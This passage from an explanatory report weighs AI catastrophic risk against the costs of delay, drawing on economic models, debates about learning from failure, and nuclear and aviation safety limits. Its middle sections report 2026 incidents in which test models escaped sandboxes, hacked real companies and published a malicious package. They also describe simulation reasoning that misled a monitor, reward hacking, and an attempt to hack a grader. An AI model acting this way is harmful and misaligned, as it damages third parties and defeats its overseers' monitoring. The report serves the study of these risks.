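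Taken too far, this reasoning lets tiny probabilities of vast losses outweigh every other concern. In the worked example, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 12 billion has the same expected loss as a 2% chance of losing 600, so it would also be a reason to wait. If the chance were one in a hundred billion, the developer should deploy at once. No evidence could distinguish one in a billion from one in a hundred billion, so the decision would depend on which number somebody happened to pick. Anyone could also block any project by imagining a large enough disaster.

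Putting a finite limit on how much any loss counts, or counting only risks with some evidence behind them, mostly prevents tiny probabilities of enormous harm from dominating a decision. The case for caution about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Carlsmith first estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5%, while nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical targets for much rarer disasters. If the best estimate for AI fell to one in a billion, most of the case for caution would disappear.

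### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) treats extinction as a finite loss and asks how much risk of it people should accept in exchange for economic growth. In his first model, an AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what the answer depends on.

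People in the model should keep using the AI as long as v(c) is less than g/δ. Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c, g is the growth rate, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. The ratio g/δ is 10, so people should use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

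How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all in any of these cases, because g/δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6.

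A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that people should accept. In the columns headed "infinite consumption", AI immediately makes everyone limitlessly rich. Halving mortality cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
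|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, limitless wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, the average American is at 6 and the ceiling is 7. An immediate jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But in present-value terms, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

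The value of longer life has no such limit. In this model, halving mortality raises the present value of a person's future by a third, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even without any growth. From an individual's point of view, dying from cancer and dying with everyone else are the same kind of risk, so a large cut in one can make up for a rise in the other.

Giving more weight to the future can make people more or less cautious, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations also benefit from longer lives.

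There are reasons to be wary of the model's higher figures. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk also varies between people. Extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so they would accept a bigger gamble than the rich. A single decision for everyone will therefore impose too much risk on some people or too little growth on others.

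The second model includes only two options, using AI now or never using it. Jones acknowledges that it might be best to delay until safety research has reduced the risk as far as it can. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. An error in the original code affected the results on how long to pause, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### What a year's delay costs

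The strongest objection to delay is that AI medicine could save lives, and Jones's mortality figures show how serious that objection can be. But a year's delay would lose one year of those benefits, which is a much smaller loss than never having them.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI would halve the number of deaths as soon as developers released it. A year's delay would then result in 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

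That figure would be lower if the calculation counted years of life, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old. It would also be lower if new treatments took years to test and manufacture, or if the calculation included future generations. But a delay that lowered the risk by only 0.01 points would cause far more deaths than it prevented, and if people learned nothing during the delay, it would cause 30 million deaths for no benefit. The disagreement is therefore about what researchers would do with the year.

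Governments could also spend money to reduce the risk, with or without a delay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. In most of the cases Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight given to future generations.

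For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. People were willing to give up that much when they could see the virus spreading and had some idea of what would slow it. It is much less certain that spending money can reduce the risk from AI nearly as reliably.

### From remedy to prevention

Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (September 2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, are adequate to deal with threats from AI. Lind quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. The threat of prosecution may deter a careless company, but courts could not respond to a harm that destroyed them. A few days earlier, a column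 in The Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), had called for slower innovation in AI, while conceding that this would be hard.

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, March 2026) argues that current frameworks, including the EU AI Act, work well for harms that authorities can detect, trace to someone and largely repair. It also argues that these frameworks lack an explicit threshold at which repair is no longer enough and extra safeguards should come before the harm. Duseja proposes one, called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm is "effectively irreversible" if people cannot restore something that works as well as before "within governance-relevant time horizons".

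The response then depends on the type of harm. If a faulty product causes damage that people can repair, ordinary remedies apply, as they would to the Replit deletion. If the damage is irreversible but local, the company is strictly liable, so it must pay even if it was not careless. If the damage is irreversible and affects a whole social system, developers have to build in precautions beforehand, including human oversight that leaves a record, limits on how uncertain a system may be when it makes a decision, and ways to trace where content came from. Mass unemployment is a separate matter for economic policy, because it can result from AI that works as intended.

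The proposal is useful because it makes regulators consider reversibility separately from severity. But its main examples are misinformation, defamation and job losses, and labels that show the source of a video would do little against a system like *AI 2027*'s Agent-4. The definition also depends heavily on the time horizon. If a town takes 20 years to recover from losing its main employer, the harm is irreversible over a five-year horizon but reversible over a 30-year one.

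If regulators used irreversibility alone as the threshold for prevention, they would sometimes prevent harms when doing so wasn't worth the cost. In the worked example, the loss of 600 is permanent, but the developer should still deploy at once if the chance of that loss is below 1.6%. Regulators would also need to consider how likely the harm is, what prevention would cost and whether they would learn anything from a delay. They would have to do this before the harm occurred, when they had the least evidence about whether anyone could repair it.

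## Whether society can learn from smaller failures first

Smaller failures could supply some of that evidence, since most technologies became safer through accidents. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed boiler rules within a few years, American engineers followed with a national code, and boiler explosions, once common, became rare.

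Society can learn from a smaller failure only if people survive it, notice it and explain it correctly, and if it resembles the larger failures they want to prevent. The boiler explosion met all four conditions. The town survived, nobody could miss the blast, engineers could examine the broken metal, and other factories had similar boilers. People were slow to notice the harm from asbestos because the cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure.

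The Replit deletion met the conditions well enough for the company to find a remedy. Few people doubt that companies can learn from failures of that size, but people disagree about whether such lessons would still hold for an AI system powerful enough to defeat its makers.

### The first critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, argue that society could not learn from smaller failures first. Adler stresses in a review that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider alignment impossible. They think humanity could solve it by trial and error, as it did flight, if it survived the failed attempts.

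Their argument divides AI development into the periods before and after a gap. Before the gap, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals, so engineers can test alignment methods on them and fix whatever goes wrong. After it, a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Methods developed on the weaker systems therefore "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

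A long record of success before the gap does not show that a method will work after it. If a method has held in 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, provided that later trials are like those 1,000. But in all of those trials the system had nothing to gain by acting against its developers, so the estimate does not cover cases where it would gain. Similarly, an employer who has watched a clerk handle small change honestly for years has learned little about whether the clerk would steal a large sum left unguarded.

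The book compares the task to launching space probes and building nuclear reactors, where careful, well-funded teams have often failed. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that a space agency can pay for another probe. Nuclear engineers also know exactly how fast neutrons must multiply for a reaction to run away, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

One reply is that developers could detect a failure early, switch the system off, and then try again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the detection scheme would then have to work the first time. Adler is "a little torn" and suspects that such schemes could add some robustness, but wouldn't want to bet on them when the stakes are so high.

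Additional safeguards add less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous system in ten. If their failures are independent, only one dangerous system in a thousand gets past all three. If they all rely on reading the system's written reasoning, and that reasoning is misleading, the three together may miss almost as many as one would alone.

The argument also assumes a fairly sharp gap. Adler quotes Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk but expects that an AI system will eventually copy itself out of a laboratory, spread like a virus and do significant damage. Lee doubts that it could cause extinction. If Lee is right, the first escape would be a warning shot, a failure serious enough to show a danger but small enough to recover from.

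AI systems could begin to misbehave suddenly even if their capabilities improve gradually. In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems behave well until their chance of winning passes a threshold. They would have to judge that chance accurately, however, and the first to act might move too early, which would give people the warning they needed.

### Warnings that might never come

Christiano had raised a related problem in *What failure looks like*. He expects people to understand broadly that automated systems might fail together, but to find the risk hard to quantify and expensive to reduce. They may therefore do little until there is a clear warning shot. But if companies get good at "nipping small failures in the bud", there may be no medium-sized warnings.

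Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents cause 1,000 small failures a year, and one in 100 grows into a failure big enough to make governments act. That gives ten medium-sized failures a year. Companies then improve until only one small failure in 10,000 grows, and governments see one medium-sized failure a decade. Medium-sized failures are now a hundred times rarer, but the probability of a much larger failure has not changed if it would come from something else, such as many industries depending on one flawed model.

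This means that a record with few accidents deserves less confidence than it seems to, and that people have to take near misses as seriously as accidents, while still addressing small failures.

According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), MIRI doesn't expect a warning clear enough to be worth waiting for, and wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable. Alexander belongs to a more moderate camp that wants to keep companies honest, study how models work, and decide on stronger measures when dangerous systems are closer and easier to understand.

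Alexander defends watchful waiting as a habit that has prevented serious mistakes. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a global response on the scale some people wanted would have been far worse. But this habit failed in early 2020, when commentators called the danger from COVID-19 speculative while the virus was already spreading in China. Many countries were unprepared despite that visible warning, so a warning shot is only useful if people act on it.

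### Resilience or anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for learning from failure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unpredicted dangers and recover from them.

Wildavsky mostly prefers resilience because people are bad at predicting which dangers are real. A society that guards against every hazard it can imagine spends money on many that never occur and has less left for those it failed to imagine, whereas wealth, knowledge and flexible institutions help against almost any hazard. He also thinks that the same activity usually brings both danger and safety. Jogging slightly raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it for the rest of the week, so a rule against any activity that adds a risk would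 make joggers less safe. Requiring proof of safety before a trial, which Wildavsky calls "trial without error", prevents people from learning what is safe.

Wildavsky accepts anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. The harder case is a danger that they can't predict well and couldn't survive. In a 1980 argument about nuclear power, the philosopher Robert Goodin said that trial and error is suitable only if the errors are likely to be small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. Wildavsky thought this standard would block too much, since nobody can promise in advance that every error will be small. He has a good point about most technologies, but Yudkowsky and Soares are applying Goodin's objection to advanced AI, which has a worse worst case than nuclear power.

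### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar preference to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings, machines and jobs around it. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from product development and from adoption, which is slow because organisations and laws change slowly. If AI transforms society over decades, there will be time to find and correct many failures.

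They also reject the idea that an AI system would suddenly have enough power to do anything it likes. They argue that a company would let an AI run its supply chain only after it had performed reliably in less important jobs, and that a system prone to disastrous misreadings of its instructions would have made similar mistakes earlier, where they mattered less. They expect people to stay in charge through ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, and think overseeing AI will become a large part of human work. Markets can help too. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and later closed its robotaxi business, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

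Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because people don't know whether it exists, and they would rather not base drastic policy on it. Restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, which makes society more fragile if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their alternatives include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences where attackers would strike. Most of these would also be useful if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence.

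They have since clarified the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), which explains that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, and that AI's effects could be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. That November, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, but that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be one. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved. The two groups still disagree mainly about whether such systems are coming soon, and whether people would get useful practice on weaker ones first.

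### The break-ins of 2026

The events of 2026 partly test whether society can learn from smaller failures first. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 runs and found three break-ins within a day. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests when the first suspicious transcripts appeared. In August, it found a fourth case in transcripts that the first search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier, where a misconfiguration had left internet access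 open.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 went to the most trouble. It found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, and set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. This required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company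 that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

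In August, CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and in September The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had entered real companies' systems during tests. By the autumn of 2026, several leading companies had let a dangerous AI use the internet, usually by accident. Alexander recalls that sceptics around 2005 used to say nobody would be stupid enough to do this.

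These failures were easy to survive, but people were bad at noticing them. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected anything, and the January break-in stayed hidden for about seven months. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published its own case. The cluster of incidents in the summer therefore reflects when companies began searching more than when the problem began.

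The cases partly support both sides of the normal-technology debate. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected pages, and PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package, so ordinary defences of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have prevented much of the harm. But their argument that a system must prove itself before anyone gives it important access did not hold here. These models gained access to real companies during testing, without anyone deciding to grant it and before slow adoption could offer any protection.

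### An explanation that changed

In its first account, in July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning suggested they believed it. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had edited the evidence at key points in the transcripts and rerun the model from there. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company regretted making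 such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The reassuring case also looked worse when researchers reran the research model from the moment it had stopped. It stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. In July the company could see only one run, in which the model happened to stop.

Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Other safeguards did better. Filters on the public version of Claude would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and new monitors built to stop sandbox escapes reliably caught the behaviour.

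Getting from the first explanation to the second took about two months and unusual access, and Anthropic still has not found a single root cause. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn its score by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. This makes reward hacking a credible cause, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than related models.

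Anthropic also recreated the conditions of the incidents to see whether other models would behave the same way. The middle column of the table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action during a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, such as planting malicious software. The last column shows how often it tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
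|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts fell fairly steadily, which looks like progress, but harmful actions did not. Mythos 5 had an unusually high rate of harmful actions, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did much better but no better than Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 came out less than six weeks after Anthropic found the incidents, so much of its training had probably finished before anyone could apply the lessons from them. Anthropic warns against reading the rates too precisely, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and any model that suspected it was in a simulation was right.

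### Pauses and delays

The incidents changed what companies were willing to do. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August, according to Axios. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

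The clearest change at Anthropic was in the views of its chief executive, Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for wanting slower progress, the other being AI's growing role in building its successors. The incident hurt nobody and cost little, but it worked as a warning shot should, by alerting someone in charge to a larger possible loss. Amodei was alarmed that a large group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

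On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its trained parameters. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

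In Wildavsky's terms, OpenAI's September pause was a response to an error and Anthropic's delay was anticipation. The distinction is not entirely clear, because Amodei's September essay shows that another company's accident had already persuaded him to be more careful.

The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to the AI Futures Project's model, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because the delay holds up only one training run, while the research that improves later models continues. Anthropic's staff still get six extra weeks to prepare before that run begins, and the delay's value depends mostly on how they use that time.

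Repeated waits would add up to a longer delay. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland predicts that if a developer did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. In both cases, research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

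Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are now worth studying. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In effect, he is claiming that current systems now resemble dangerous ones closely enough to teach people about them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful operation solves most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that even Anthropic's standards would be nearly good enough for superintelligence. None of them can point to a test that would show how far lessons from current systems apply to dangerous ones.

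### From 39% to 3.1%

Sandbox tests provide the best evidence that developers can learn from these failures. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this kind. A model gets a routine task in an insecure sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The test includes 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency, but they never give the model permission to leave. The whole test runs inside a second, secure sandbox, so a model that escapes the first one doesn't reach any real systems.

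Siren separates three things that a single percentage can hide: whether a model reaches outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether it does so without a reasonable belief that it is allowed to. Unauthorised use fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and then to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they mostly left alone what they found.

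Mythos 5.1's results also depended heavily on the test. The model never tried to escape in Anthropic's recreation of the incidents, but it used outside resources without authorisation in about one in eight Siren scenarios. A developer who had seen only the first result might have thought the problem was solved.

Simple precautions help a good deal, and other companies can copy them. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the model was told what kind of sandbox it was in, what the limits were, and that it should stop and report when it lacked permission. Adding a way to report security holes and a check on each action before it runs brought misaligned use down to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested.

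Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models behave better. It suspects that training examples about respecting boundaries helped, but other causes are possible, including the models' awareness of being tested. Unless a developer knows why a behaviour stopped, it can't be confident that the behaviour won't return in a more capable model.

For ordinary failures, the improvement is valuable whatever the cause. Suppose a company's agents face 1,000 temptations of this kind a day. At Mythos 5's rate they would misuse outside resources 258 times, and at a rate of 1% they would do so 10 times, which a security team could investigate. The same reduction is worth less if the failure is one nobody could reverse, because a single one of the 10 remaining cases could matter as much as the 248 prevented.

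These tests also target a behaviour researchers already knew about. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe, and it added the missing test only after Mythos 5 had put malicious software on strangers' computers. The company thinks similar gaps probably remain.

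## What nuclear power and aviation do about severe failures

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, thinks AI companies have to stop waiting until something goes wrong to add safeguards. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he describes OpenAI's method as trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and adds that these failures are growing as systems become more capable.

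Robinson wants AI laboratories to work like nuclear plants and the aviation industry. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* describes the proposal as layers of redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson writes, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That same week, it cancelled the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. Some of what the nuclear and aviation industries know would help AI companies, but some of it depends on features of reactors and aircraft that AI doesn't share.

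### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Aviation regulators decide how reliable a system must be based on what would happen if it failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five classes. The lowest class has no effect on safety, and the table shows the other four. The last column gives the number of failures to expect in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, if one type of failure happens as often as the limit allows.

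| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Expected in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | May exceed 600 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 600 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, or a few people die or suffer serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | 6 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 0.06 |

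In aviation, the maximum allowed probability of a failure falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity above "major". The term "catastrophic" covers much smaller harms in aviation than in writing about AI.

Regulators derived the strictest limit from historical accident rates. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than this rate of one system-caused accident per ten million hours, but nobody could check a design against the total without analysing every system together. They therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" according to the training company Sassofia (2024), that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing one in ten million equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The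 International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure in the same way and notes that European regulators plan to apply it to electric air taxis flying over cities.

The limit protects passengers only if engineers put each failure in the right class. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. A single faulty sensor could activate the software. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

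AI developers could not repeat this calculation because they have neither a long accident record nor a list of possible failures. Even a rough count of a hundred possible failures would be a guess, since AI systems still fail in ways that surprise their developers. An aircraft part also has a fixed job, so engineers can trace the effects of its failure. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because the same error could be minor in a holiday plan but catastrophic in a power station.

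A per-hour limit would also allow far more harm if applied to AI agents. A million agents running around the clock would work about 8.8 billion hours a year, so at aviation's limit, each type of failure would cause about nine catastrophes a year.

### Core damage and large releases

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and it adopted a similar limit for cancer deaths. An American's yearly risk of accidental death was about one in 2,000, so the limit for accidental deaths was about one in two million a year.

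Regulators can't observe so small a risk directly, so they use two proxies. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material before nearby residents can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years. If such a release killed one in 30 of the nearest residents, their yearly risk of dying from one would be one in three million, which is within the limit. For new designs, the NRC set a stricter goal of at most one large release in a million years.

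The gap between core damage and a large release reflects the difference in their severity. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted. The owner lost an expensive reactor, but the containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material, so the neighbours received very little radiation.

A frequency-consequence curve extends this idea to every accident that engineers can foresee. They plot how often they expect each accident to happen against how much harm it would do, and every point must fall below a line that slopes downwards. Under a method that the NRC accepts for new types of reactor, an accident that exposes someone at the edge of the site to 25 rem of radiation may happen at most once in 10,000 years. One that exposes them to 750 rem, which would probably kill them, may happen at most once in two million years. The dose is 30 times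 larger, but the accident must be 200 times rarer, so the limit is stricter for one large accident than for many small ones with the same total dose.

Reactors have melted down more often than the targets allow. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is a rate of about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the US limit. The average includes Soviet designs that the NRC would never have licensed, but the Fukushima reactors had an American design.

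Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 is about one in a thousand a year, or roughly 2,000 times the NRC's limit for sudden deaths. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares a personal judgement with a design goal, but no regulator would license a reactor with a risk close to Carlsmith's estimate.

Extending the curve to AI would produce unusable numbers. Suppose a regulator allowed one accident that kills ten people every 100,000 years, and lowered the allowed frequency of larger accidents only in proportion to the deaths. The limit for human extinction would then be once in 80 trillion years, and no evidence could show that an AI system met it. The curve also leaves out reversibility. Aviation can manage without it because regulators can ground a dangerous aircraft, as they did the 737 MAX, and revise the rules before it flies again.

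### The limit of testing

Nobody can confirm a limit of one in a billion hours by flying aircraft and counting accidents. If failures happen at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T.

Under the statistical rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and a single failure would require still more testing.

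Two papers applied this reasoning to software in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, also argued that engineers could not avoid the problem by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which would again require an impossible amount of testing. An earlier experiment had given reason to doubt that they do. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of one program and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

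Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for T hours without failing, its chance of running another T hours without failing is only about even. Knowing that a good team wrote the program raises confidence, but not nearly enough to show that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion.

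Aviation therefore relies mostly on other evidence. Engineers measure the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to observe, and use them to calculate how often dangerous combinations of failures would occur. Nuclear engineers do the same for pumps, valves and generators. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no such rate to measure. Instead, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned series of checks for mistakes in a system's requirements, design and construction. The checks are stricter where a failure would do more harm. The FAA also insists that engineers use numbers to support their judgement, not replace it.

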